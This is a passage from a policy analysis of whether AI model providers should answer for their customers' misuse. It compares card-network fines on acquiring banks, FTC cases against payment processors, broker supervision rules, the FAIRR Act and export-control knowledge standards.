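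The game also doesn't measure harm, so it can't show how much safety is worth paying for. If both firms contribute equally, each earns the most by contributing 1.0, which floors of 1.0 and 2.0 would achieve. But a regulator would still need to know what the public gains from higher or lower floors.

The provider's safety floor also governs its own conduct and is not an upstream penalty, so the case for floors on both firms mainly supports duties such as testing AI models before release. Among upstream penalties, liability for failure to supervise is the most similar to a floor, because it also requires a minimum effort from the provider. Laufer and colleagues warn against using their model to choose between taxes and product liability, and the same warning applies to choosing between safety floors and upstream penalties.

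The reasoning about how a provider responds to rules for its customers does carry over, and it may matter more when some customers are dishonest. Suppose a law requires every business that offers debt advice to block misleading promises, and the provider then drops its own filter because its customers now have to do that work. An honest debt charity will install a replacement, but a dishonest debt firm won't, so the rule will have removed a safeguard from the product that needed it. Whether a provider would do this depends on what else the filter does for it, such as protecting its reputation.

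Laufer and colleagues mention a real dispute closer to this situation. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving firms that Amazon had hired to deliver parcels, and described strict Amazon policies that put those firms under pressure. Amazon denies liability for such crashes, saying the contractor is responsible. As Laufer and colleagues suggest, this may be an example of a large company spending less on safety because someone else is legally responsible, but it doesn't establish that Amazon would have acted differently under another rule. Amazon also sets the terms on which its contractors work, so it is more directly involved in their conduct than a model provider usually is in a deployer's.

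Some labour regulators have responded to disputes over contract work with joint employment, under which several companies share duties to the same workers. This is closer to the two floors in the game than to making a company fully liable for whatever its contractor does.

### What deployers know that providers don't

The best argument for putting duties on deployers is that they know how people will use the product. Laufer accepts this in his article. The company that summarises doctors' notes knows which mistakes could hurt a patient, whereas its provider can't anticipate every clinical use. A debt charity knows which country's insolvency law applies to its clients and which answers they are likely to misunderstand. If its chatbot gives bad advice, the charity is usually better placed than the provider to notice and correct it.

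*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines this argument as it applies to businesses that modify a foundation model, for instance by training it further on their own data. It doesn't cover deployers that use a model unmodified. The paper argues that the original providers are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt their models for every industry, and can't predict every change that customers will make.

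Some changes that customers make to a model make it more dangerous. A provider might train its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a customer might undo that training, perhaps deliberately. Even a legitimate improvement can add an ability that somebody else misuses. If the law covers only the provider, the regulator may have no direct way to intervene when the provider's safeguards fail. A provider that is responsible for every modification may also forbid too many of them.

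The businesses that modify models are difficult to regulate because they range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world, and are growing in number. Rules tend to burden the small ones most. These businesses may also know too little about the original model to identify the risks they have created, so they could be unable to carry out a legal duty to control those risks.

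Williams and colleagues conclude that governments will need to regulate providers, including with some duty to limit the risks from modifications. They would place duties directly on downstream businesses only where those businesses can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They agree with Laufer and colleagues that rules for deployers alone are not enough, but this isn't independent evidence, because they assume from the start that governments will regulate providers and ask what else is needed.

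Safeguards built by the provider are easier to justify for some harms than for others. A safeguard against advice on chemical weapons is useful in almost any product, so it makes sense for the provider to build it once. But whether an answer about bankruptcy is misleading depends on who is asking and where they live, and a provider that tried to prevent every such mistake might have to stop its model from discussing debt at all.

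A deployer's knowledge of the context is a reason to rely on it only if it intends to use that knowledge well. The debt firm used what it knew about its customers' circumstances to make its messages more persuasive. In a fraud like this, the deployer's better knowledge is not a reason to leave the provider out, but the provider still needs a practical way to intervene. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model it hosts can restrict the changes they make. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights, so penalizing it for what a customer's modified version did would punish the original decision to release them.

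## Card payments: banks fined for the merchants they sign up

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard already penalise banks for what their merchants sell. A website that sells fake medicine usually has its contract with a bank or payment company, not with Mastercard, so Mastercard fines the bank. The bank recovers the money from the website if it can, and may close the account. This is tiered liability, in which each company in a supply chain is held responsible for the conduct of the one below it.

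### Who answers for whom

When someone pays an online shop by card, the money passes between two banks. The issuing bank gave the customer the card. The acquiring bank, or acquirer, gives the shop access to the card network and pays it the proceeds. The network connects the two banks and sets rules for both. Most shops never deal with an acquirer directly and instead sign up with a payment processor or payment facilitator, such as Stripe or Square, which has a bank's approval to bring in merchants.

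The card networks require a processor to find out who a merchant is, where it is and what it sells, and to check it against a list of merchants they have previously excluded. The processor must then watch for warning signs, such as a high share of disputed payments. If these point to fraud, the bank and the processor must cut the merchant off and tell the networks why. Two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, describe these requirements in *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026).

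Acquirers also have their own money at stake. If the debt firm's 400 clients had paid by card and complained in time, their banks could have reversed the payments through chargebacks, refunding the clients and taking the money back from the firm's acquirer. The acquirer would then have had to recover it from the firm, which had only $20,000 left, so the acquirer could have lost the other $380,000. This exposure is close to the residual liability that Hay and Spier recommend, and it gives acquirers a reason to check merchants even without fines.

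### How Visa calculates its charges

Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program took its present form in 2025, when Visa merged three older schemes. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) gives the formula, which covers payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

All three are monthly counts, so a disputed $5 payment counts as much as a disputed $1,000 one. A payment with a stolen card can count twice, once when the bank reports the fraud and again when the cardholder disputes the payment. The table shows the thresholds for the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, along with the charges listed in PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026).

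| Who crosses the threshold | Monthly ratio | Charge per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.50% to just under 0.70% | $4, since January 2026 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.70% or more | $8, since October 2025 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.50% or more (2.20% before April 2026) | $8 |

Each threshold also requires at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The merchant threshold applies only if the acquirer is in neither of the two acquirer bands. A first breach in any 12 months brings a grace period, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a notice from the payment company Checkout.com.

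The program applies directly to acquirers, but the charges travel down the chain. PayPal warns merchants that if their acquirer lands in either band, every merchant with a ratio of 0.50% or more will pay the charge on its own fraud reports and disputes. Suppose an acquirer has this month:

| Merchants | Settled transactions | Fraud reports | Disputes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shops | 1,700,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 0.30% |
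| A travel agency | 200,000 | 500 | 900 | 0.70% |
| A subscription seller | 100,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 4.50% |
| Whole portfolio | 2,000,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 0.55% |

The acquirer is above standard, so the charge is $4 per report or dispute. The subscription seller owes $18,000 for its 4,500, and the travel agency owes $5,600 for its 1,400. If the acquirer drops the subscription seller, the acquirer's ratio falls to 0.34% and nobody owes anything. The travel agency therefore pays only because it shares an acquirer with a much worse merchant.

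The acquirer could also sign up a big, safe retailer. If the retailer added 500,000 transactions and only 500 reports and disputes, the acquirer's ratio would fall to 0.46%, although the subscription seller would be cheating as many people as before. The merchant threshold would then apply to the seller, whose bill would rise to $36,000 at $8 per report or dispute, but the travel agency would pay nothing.

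In Hua and Spier's model, the supplier faces the same penalty for every harmful customer it misses. Under Visa's program, an acquirer faces no charge until its average ratio gets too high, so an acquirer at 0.30% gains nothing under the program by catching one more fraud. Small frauds can also fall below the program's minimum count of 1,500. Even if all 400 of the debt firm's clients had disputed their payments in the same month, the firm would have stayed well below that minimum. It would have met the minimum in Visa's region for central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which is 150 reports and disputes worth at least $75,000.

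Visa has separate standards for the controls an acquirer must have in place beforehand. DECTA's *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers* points out that an acquirer can keep its ratio low and still fail those standards. Visa therefore penalizes acquirers for poor procedures as well as poor results.

The ratio works because cheated customers complain to their own bank, and the complaint reaches the network with the merchant identified. AI has no similar system, so no institution would have passed complaints from the debt firm's clients to the firm's model provider.

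### Mastercard's banned sales and its list of terminated merchants

Mastercard can fine an acquirer over a single sale under its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation program, which dates from 2005. The program covers transactions that are illegal or could damage Mastercard's brand. SQ Magazine reports that the relevant rule, 5.12.7, extends to content that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". An acquirer can therefore face a penalty for a sale that broke no law.

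According to LegitScript's *BRAM and VIRP Basics Info Sheet* (2023), fines under Visa's equivalent program were typically five figures per transaction, and severe violations could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Repeat offences raise the fine, as does failing to close the merchant's account properly. Mastercard reduced the fine by 75% to 100% if the acquirer used an approved monitoring company, but Visa offered no such reduction. LegitScript is one of the approved companies, so it has an interest in advertising the discount. The discount works as a partial safe harbour, since an illegal sale still triggers the penalty but an acquirer that paid for monitoring may owe little or nothing.

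When an acquirer terminates a merchant for reasons such as fraud, illegal sales or too many chargebacks, it has to add the merchant to MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants), a Mastercard database that other acquirers check before they accept a new customer. An entry generally lasts five years. To get off the list sooner, a merchant normally has to persuade the acquirer that listed it to report that the entry was a mistake. If the merchant was listed for poor card data security, the acquirer can instead confirm that it now meets the standard. The acquirer has little to gain from helping, since it has already lost the customer and would often have to admit an error.

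A listing is not a formal ban. Some processors still serve listed merchants, and at least one processor has been taken to court for doing so.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

In September 2026 the Canadian processor Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million to settle charges that it had served merchants it knew, or should have known, were deceiving people. The FTC alleged that Nuvei had processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a foreign tech-support scam. According to the complaint, Nuvei's underwriters had called the scam "very bad", but Nuvei kept the account and helped the scammers avoid the card networks' monitoring. Nuvei must now screen and monitor its merchants, and may no longer serve tech-support sellers that use telemarketing or pop-up warnings.

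Ferguson and Meador argue that such a case requires proof of knowledge, which the FTC had never before stated. They write that any processor that accepts unproven merchants will eventually handle a fraudulent payment, even if it takes every standard precaution. If that alone made it liable, it would accept only well-established businesses.

Visa's program is some evidence against this argument, because it charges acquirers regardless of how careful they were, and small merchants can still get accounts. But Visa's charges are only a few dollars per report and start at a threshold, whereas the FTC can seek repayment of what consumers lost. How many honest businesses strict liability would exclude depends on the size of the penalty, and Ferguson and Meador don't estimate the number.

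The knowledge test also covers more than actual knowledge. The FTC will assume that a processor knows whatever it would have discovered by following the checks that the card networks require. A processor therefore can't protect itself by not looking, as online services could under the early CompuServe and Prodigy decisions. In practice, the test is close to liability for failure to supervise, with the networks' private rules as the standard of care.

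The FTC also treats it as unfair for a processor to ignore its own written policies when they would require it to drop a fraudulent merchant. This could encourage processors to write weaker policies, but the card networks' rules set a minimum. AI providers also write their own usage policies, but no equivalent of the card networks sets a minimum for them. If a regulator held providers to those policies, they might respond by weakening them.

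Penalties for processors have been much smaller than the losses. In May 2026 a federal court ordered the processor Cliq, formerly CardFlex, and two of its executives to pay $6.5 million for breaking a 2015 settlement with the FTC, as Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (May 18-29, 2026)* (2026) reported. The company had processed about $53 million for one group of merchants involved in a criminal fraud. It had processed more than $592 million for another merchant after a network put that merchant on its high-risk list, according to Orrick's *Court imposes $6.5M sanction on payment processor for allegedly enabling high-risk merchants* (2026).

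The FTC had asked for $52.9 million, the loss linked to the first group. The court refused because Cliq had processed the payments but had not itself sold anything to the victims. It instead based the amount partly on Cliq's gross revenue, and it declined to ban the two executives from the industry.

Whether such sums deter a processor depends on what it earns from a fraud and how likely it is to get caught. Nuvei's payment was about 16% of the money it allegedly handled for Reimage, but the settlement covered other merchants too, so the real percentage is lower. Even with a penalty of 16%, a processor that charged 4% to handle such sales would roughly break even if the authorities caught one scheme in four.

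### Visa and the payments to Pornhub's owner

Plaintiffs in private lawsuits have had to show more than that a payment company knew of a merchant's misconduct. In June 2021 Serena Fleites sued Visa and MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub, over sexual videos of her as a child that had appeared on the site. She argued that Visa kept processing MindGeek's payments although it knew about such material.

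The court refused to dismiss Visa from the case in 2022. Vice reported that the court found one could infer Visa had intended to help MindGeek make money from the videos. Visa's chief executive, in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022), strongly disagreed and noted that courts must accept a plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage. Visa and Mastercard suspended card payments to MindGeek's advertising business that year.

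In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu dismissed all the claims against Visa but allowed Fleites to revise some of them. He accepted that she had plausibly alleged Visa knew of serious misconduct. But conspiracy also requires an agreement and an intent to further the unlawful purpose, and he saw only a passive commercial relationship, as Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025) explains.

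The revised complaint alleged that Visa had agreed to help MindGeek make the illegal conduct less visible, partly by suggesting changes to words and descriptions on the site. On July 9, 2026, Hsu allowed the federal trafficking-conspiracy claim to proceed. His reason, quoted in Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, was that Visa had "singled out a particular merchant" and advised it on avoiding regulatory scrutiny. He also allowed a claim under California's unfair competition law but permanently dismissed a separate civil conspiracy claim, according to Payments Dive. On July 22, he rejected Visa's request to sanction the plaintiffs' lawyers for allegations Visa called baseless. The two sides then asked him to give Visa until September 8 to respond to the complaint.

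Visa also faces 14 related cases, and the allegations remain unproved. In November 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement between the companies behind Pornhub and victims in separate class actions, Law360 reported.

The FTC can bring a case against a processor that should have known about a fraud, but under Hsu, a victim suing for conspiracy must show that the processor meant to help. Hsu's reasoning would probably protect an AI provider that merely left the debt firm's account open after a complaint, but it might not protect one whose staff had suggested wording that would attract fewer complaints.

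### Whether the programmes reduce fraud

There is little public evidence that the networks' programmes reduce fraud. Visa's fact sheet describes its programme's aims and thresholds but gives no figures for fraud before and after. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Visa changed both the formula and the thresholds. Merchants can also improve their ratios without becoming more honest, because Visa leaves out disputes they resolve through its pre-dispute services. A fraudulent seller can therefore refund everyone who complains and keep the other customers' money.

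The FTC has accused several processors of load balancing, which means spreading a merchant's sales over several accounts so that none of them attracts attention. This is indirect evidence that the thresholds have an effect, since there would otherwise be little reason to evade them. But the same cases show that merchants can evade them for years with a processor's help, and Cliq's $592 million shows how much business a listed merchant can still do.

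### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

The harm to lawful sellers is easier to see. On July 16, 2025, Steam, the largest online store for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed payment processors and financial institutions, as 404 Media reported in *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Later that month itch.io, a site popular with independent developers, removed adult games from its search results. The advocacy group Collective Shout had just sent an open letter to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, accusing them of profiting from games that depicted rape, incest and child abuse.

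Mastercard denied responsibility. Valve, which owns Steam, gave a different account, which GamingOnLinux published in *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to distribute legal games. The processors rejected that answer, citing Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Valve also said that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and their acquiring banks.

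Both accounts could be largely true. Mastercard can fine the acquirer for an offensive sale, so it does not need to demand that a store remove any particular game. The acquirer has to guess what Mastercard would find offensive, and it loses very little if it guesses too strictly. Yale was in the same position when it blocked Napster. Tiered penalties can thus lead to a ban that no company accepts responsibility for, and a seller that wants to object may not know whom to persuade.

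A teacher at New York University told 404 Media, in *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, that itch.io's search had also hidden non-sexual games about difficult subjects. By early August the site was restoring free adult games, which involve no card payment.

Mastercard has since raised the price of serving whole categories of merchants. According to PayPal's guide, its 2026 fees for online sellers of adult content, gambling, tobacco and several other products in the United States are $1,000 a year for registration plus 0.1% of sales, whether or not the seller has broken any rule. If the processor passes this on, a seller with $20,000 in Mastercard sales pays about 5% of that amount, while one with $10 million pays about 0.1%.

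### Operation Choke Point

Government pressure on banks has produced similar complaints. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors that gave fraudulent merchants access to customers' accounts. CommerceWest Bank settled a case in which the department accused it of ignoring "a parade of red flags" about a processor that was defrauding hundreds of thousands of people. The bank denied that any employee had knowingly helped but acknowledged that the processor had deserved more scrutiny, according to The Daily Signal's *Justice Department Takes Credit for Second Operation Choke Point Settlement*.

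Critics in Congress said that the operation was driving banks away from lawful businesses such as gun sellers and payday lenders. The department formally ended it in August 2017 but maintained that the operation had uncovered crimes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017). Two years later the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, settled a related lawsuit. In a letter quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC settles Operation Choke Point lawsuit* (2019), the FDIC acknowledged that some of its employees had treated payday lenders in ways inconsistent with its policies and had created "misperceptions" about those policies.

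The Intercept's *More Trump Populism* (2017) puts more of the blame on the payments industry. It reports that the Justice Department wanted processors to act on customer complaints and chargebacks, but that an industry association warned congressional staff that its members would cut off "things liberals like, like birth control". Opponents of the operation publicised the case of Lovability, a condom start-up whose payments a JPMorgan Chase subsidiary had refused to process.

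If The Intercept is right, some exclusions were partly a lobbying tactic, and blaming them all on the policy would exaggerate the harm it did. But the FDIC's admission shows that the problem was partly real. Officials had pressured banks over lawful customers, and the banks had no clear rule on how much checking was enough.

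## Securities brokers: a duty to supervise, with a defence for reasonable procedures

Securities brokers in the United States have a clearer rule about how much checking is enough. They must run certain checks on every customer order and watch customers' trading for signs of manipulation. If a customer breaks the law anyway, the broker's liability depends largely on whether its procedures were reasonable and whether its staff followed them.

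### Why traders need a broker

A broker-dealer is a licensed firm that trades securities for customers, for itself or both. Stock exchanges take orders only from their members, so everyone else has to go through a broker. Fast trading firms often want their own computers to send orders to the exchange in the broker's name, an arrangement called direct or sponsored market access. A broker that offers this access is in a similar position to a provider of hosted AI models. Both have customers who use the service faster than any employee could follow, but both can cut those customers off.

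Some brokers used to let these orders reach the exchange without running their own checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice with *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), usually known as the market access rule or Rule 15c3-5.

### What the market access rule requires

Under the rule, which Nasdaq reprints as *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker needs controls reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if:

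- it would take the customer over a credit limit that the broker set in advance;
- its price or size suggests a mistake, or it looks like a duplicate;
- it breaks a rule that applies before an order goes in, such as those on short selling;
- the customer may not trade that security, or the broker has not authorised the person sending the order.

Suppose a customer with a credit limit of $1 million wants 10,000 shares at $50 each but types 100,000. The order would cost $5 million, so the broker's system rejects it without anyone having to ask what the customer meant. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive an immediate report of each completed trade so that they can look for suspicious patterns.

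The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. The only exception is for customers that are themselves broker-dealers. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that the broker may hand over specific regulatory checks to such a customer by contract, but only if the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The broker remains responsible overall.

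Every year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. This certification makes it harder for the chief executive to blame a failure on junior staff.

### Failure to supervise

Brokers also answer for the people they supervise. Under Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC can censure a broker, restrict its business, or suspend or revoke its registration if someone under its supervision broke securities law and the broker failed reasonably to supervise that person. The broker has a defence if it meets two conditions:

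1. It had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such a violation as far as practicable.
2. It reasonably carried out its duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was disregarding them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, enforces a similar duty under its Rule 3110. Two settlements from April 2026, which FINRA (2026) summarised, show how a firm can fail either condition. Cambridge Investment Research had no system for tracking how often its salespeople moved customers from one annuity to another. It missed 22 inappropriate exchanges by one salesperson, which cost 14 customers about $130,000 in fees. FINRA fined the firm $150,000 and made it repay the customers. J.P. Morgan Securities had a system, which produced thousands of alerts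 about the customers of one representative whose strategy was risky, but the firm failed to act reasonably on them. It paid a $3.25 million fine, on top of more than $55 million to customers who had complained. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

Customers don't normally count as people under a broker's supervision. Regulators therefore penalise brokers over customers' trading mainly through the market access rule and Rule 3110. Both rules require the broker's controls to be "reasonably designed", so in practice a broker with good procedures has much the same protection as the defence for reasonable procedures would give.

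However, Section 15(b)(4)(E) applies only if someone under supervision committed a violation, whereas the SEC can penalise a broker for missing market-access controls even if no customer did anything wrong. In that respect, the market access rule governs the broker's own conduct and is not strictly an upstream penalty, although customers' suspicious trading often brings the broker's failings to light.

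Suppose a customer creates a false appearance of demand by placing orders it intends to cancel, which is called spoofing. Strict liability would make the broker pay even if it had investigated every alert and the customer had lied convincingly. A rule that required knowledge would clear a broker that never looked. A duty to supervise would make that broker liable without penalising one that had supervised carefully. The drawback is that a firm that has just missed a fraud tends to look careless in hindsight.

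### Brokers penalised over their customers' trading

Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, was consistently one of the five largest firms by trading volume on Nasdaq. In June 2014, the SEC (2014) brought charges alleging that from July 2011 into 2013 Wedbush had let most of its market-access customers send orders through trading platforms whose settings it did not exclusively control. Some of these customers were firms with thousands of essentially anonymous traders overseas. Wedbush lacked the required pre-trade checks and did not limit access to people it had approved. Its customers' trading also put Wedbush in breach of other rules, including those on short sales. In a settlement announced that November, Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $2.44 million.

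The penalty did not solve the problem. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Wedbush Securities for deficient review of customers’ trading activities* reports that FINRA later fined Wedbush again. Starting in June 2015, seven months after the settlement, about 90 electronic customers traded 13.5 billion shares through Wedbush without any review for manipulation. After another broker warned it about one customer, Wedbush closed that account but did not check the others.

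Regulators can also act against the people in charge. In 2019 FINRA and several exchanges permanently barred Samuel Lek, the former chief executive of the New York broker Lek Securities, over repeated failures to prevent market manipulation. The firm agreed to pay $900,000, restrict certain foreign intraday trading and accept an independent monitor, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA, Exchanges Bar Brokerage Firm's Ex-CEO Over Failure to Prevent Market Manipulation* (2019). Lek and the firm neither admitted nor denied the charges. A permanent bar ends an executive's career in the industry, so it may be a stronger deterrent than a fine that the firm pays.

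In September 2025 Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker, agreed to pay $1 million to FINRA and several exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings. FINRA (2025) found that Velocity had surveillance software but had not enabled the part that detects trades arranged in advance. It left that part off even after other brokers had asked about possible prearranged trading by more than 40 of Velocity's customers. When Velocity turned it on, the software produced more than 10,000 alerts in two months, and nobody reviewed them.

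Staff closed another 147,000 alerts without investigating. For part of that time, a single employee with other duties handled all of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*. New software introduced in July 2023 generated about 15.2 million more alerts, of which over 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025. FINRA described the trading only as potentially manipulative, so it fined Velocity for failing to review alerts, not for any proven wrongdoing by a customer.

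A supervision rule works only if breaking it costs more than complying, and the fine may have been too small for that. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 147,000 alerts would have taken 24,500 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. If each person cost $100,000, Velocity saved about $1.2 million by not reviewing those alerts, and that excludes the 15.2 million later ones.

Most of those alerts were probably false alarms, and better settings would have produced fewer. But a firm can set its alerts too narrowly. In April 2026 Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, agreed to pay $250,000, partly because its alerts for spoofing excluded some potentially manipulative trading. FINRA's summary does not specify whether customers placed the orders.

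### Why supervision is practical for brokers

Brokers must register, hold minimum capital and obey regulators who can put them out of business, so they are easier to find and fine than many of their customers. A trader whom one broker rejects can try another, but the second has the same duties, and the trader has no unlicensed route onto an exchange. This largely meets Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrongdoing.

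Orders also come in a standard format, with a security, a quantity and usually a price, so a computer can compare each one with a limit in a fraction of a second, and a regulator can check whether the limit made sense. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a case in which a firm paid $85,000, though it concerned mistaken orders rather than misconduct by customers. The exchange objected to the firm's volume limit of 500% of a stock's average daily trading, which the firm later cut to 30%. It also objected to a 5% price limit where its own guideline was 3%.

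Regulators can check brokers' conduct without relying on what the brokers tell them. FINRA examines brokers and monitors trading across exchanges, so it can notice patterns that no single broker would see. The Velocity case began with this cross-market surveillance, according to a settlement document from the exchange MIAX Pearl.

Manipulation is much harder to check for than breaches of credit or price limits. A spoofed order looks exactly like an honest one when it arrives, and only a pattern of cancellations suggests the trader's intent. Pre-trade limits can't catch spoofing, so the broker depends on people to review alerts, and Wedbush and Velocity failed at that review. Fraud committed with an AI model is more like spoofing than an oversized order, since the debt firm's messages looked much like an honest adviser's. Whether a model provider could run comparable checks depends on what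 it can see of its customers' businesses.

### A proposal to extend liability to AI

In December 2023 Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), or FAIRR Act. Many securities offences require proof of a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. Algorithms have no mind, and WatersTechnology's *Fighting FAIRR* describes the bill as an attempt to close the loophole this creates. The bill would have treated anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model as having the required state of mind for whatever the model did. They could have escaped liability by showing that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing suitable written procedures, a defence that closely resembles the one brokers have.

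*AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024), a commentary first published in The Regulatory Review and republished by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes the bill. It relies on the economic principle that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A registered firm that uses a general AI model has compliance staff who know securities law, so it can prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer. An individual may know no securities law, but legal advice about one planned activity should still cost less than a programme to prevent every violation that any user might commit.

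Cato accepts that a single, easily identified defendant would save legal costs. But it predicts that regulators and private plaintiffs would pursue rich AI companies instead of the people who broke the law.

The bill may not have reached AI providers. Its sponsors said in *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond* (2023) that it made anyone who "uses" an AI model responsible for the model's compliance. A separate clause about defective design refers to the "developer" of a model, which suggests that the drafters meant the main clause for someone else. Still, the concern was reasonable, because a court could have found that a company selling a model to a broker causes the model's deployment.

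The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026) on August 6, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, the new bill would have the SEC write rules on how brokers, dealers and other market participants test, monitor and limit their AI. The summary does not mention the state-of-mind clause. If the clause is gone, the new bill puts the duty mainly on the regulated firms, as Cato wanted.

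### Testing the cheapest-avoider argument

Cato's argument is convincing for a registered firm. At Great Point Capital, one representative sent customers over a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated claims about private investments, and the staff assigned to review them marked every one "compliant". If an AI model had written the emails, the firm would still have been much better placed than the model's provider to check them, because it knew what it was selling and already had reviewers. *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (Sallis, Mortimore and Kabalaoui, 2026) reports that the SEC and FINRA have both made clear that existing duties, including supervision, cover firms' use of AI.

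The argument is weaker for honest individuals because it rests on comparing one person's legal bill with the cost of the provider's whole programme, which the provider can spread over all its users. If a programme costs $5 million a year and spares 10,000 people a $2,000 legal bill each, it saves $15 million overall. The programme would have to work about as well as a lawyer's advice, which is plausible for a simple warning but not for a complicated investment.

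AI agents that trade on a customer's behalf complicate the comparison further. In June, Foster, Sherman and five other members of Congress wrote to the SEC about brokerage platforms that let customers connect agents built by other companies (Foster and Sherman 2026). The platforms had said in their disclosures that they did not control or supervise the agents, and the members asked what liability the developers had. If an agent sends an order that exceeds the customer's credit limit, the broker's checks should stop it, whoever built the agent. But those checks won't stop a long series of small, foolish trades. If the fault lies in the model and affects thousands of customers, the developer may be able to fix it more cheaply than anyone else.

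An unregistered fraudster is a different problem. Suppose a man uses a model to write hundreds of posts praising a worthless stock he owns, then sells when the price rises. He is the cheapest avoider, since he could prevent the fraud by not committing it. But he doesn't want legal advice, and if his money is abroad, liability won't deter him.

Of the companies that the law can still influence, his broker is probably better placed than the AI provider to detect this. The broker knows his name and can see that he bought before the price rose and sold at the top, while the provider sees only enthusiastic writing about a company.

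A fraudster who sells fake investments directly to the public needs no broker. Like the debt firm, he can take payment by card or bank transfer, and his victims will probably complain to their banks first. The AI provider is the cheapest avoider still within reach only if the payment companies can't stop the fraudster, or if the provider has evidence they lack, such as one account producing the same false prospectus under 50 company names. Cato's reasoning is compatible with penalizing a provider that ignores such evidence. It is a much stronger argument against making AI providers liable for securities violations in general.

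## Export control: sellers answer for their buyers, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Exporters can also be liable because of who their customers are, but liability depends mainly on what the exporter knew. An American company that sells advanced technology abroad must consider who will use it and for what, and an unlicensed sale to the wrong buyer can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces most of these rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations. In 2026 Commerce used them to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models and to control foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

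### What a seller is supposed to know

Many exports need a licence because of the product and its destination, and others because of the buyer or the buyer's plans. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, universities and other organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers usually need a licence to supply them. Separate end-use rules cover purposes such as building missiles or chemical weapons, and can apply to products that would otherwise not need a licence. A company that makes ordinary cooling fans may need a licence if it knows a buyer will use them to produce missiles.

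Under the regulations, a seller knows a fact if it is certain of the fact or has "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning more. The regulations don't set a minimum probability.

BIS also publishes a list of red flags. A customer may refuse to say what a product is for, order something that doesn't suit its business, offer cash for a very expensive machine, or turn down the usual installation and training. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally believe what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. If there is one, the seller must ask questions, and must hold off or apply for a licence if the answers don't resolve the concern. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers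 from discussing how they will use the product.

So an exporter can't protect itself by refusing to look. But the rule works best when the seller learns about its customers in the ordinary course of business. A salesperson who spends six months negotiating the sale of a $5 million machine will learn a lot about the buyer. The debt firm signed up for AI access through a web form and never spoke to anyone at the provider, so the provider had little chance to see a red flag. The FTC's test for payment processors is stricter, because it presumes they ran the standard checks.

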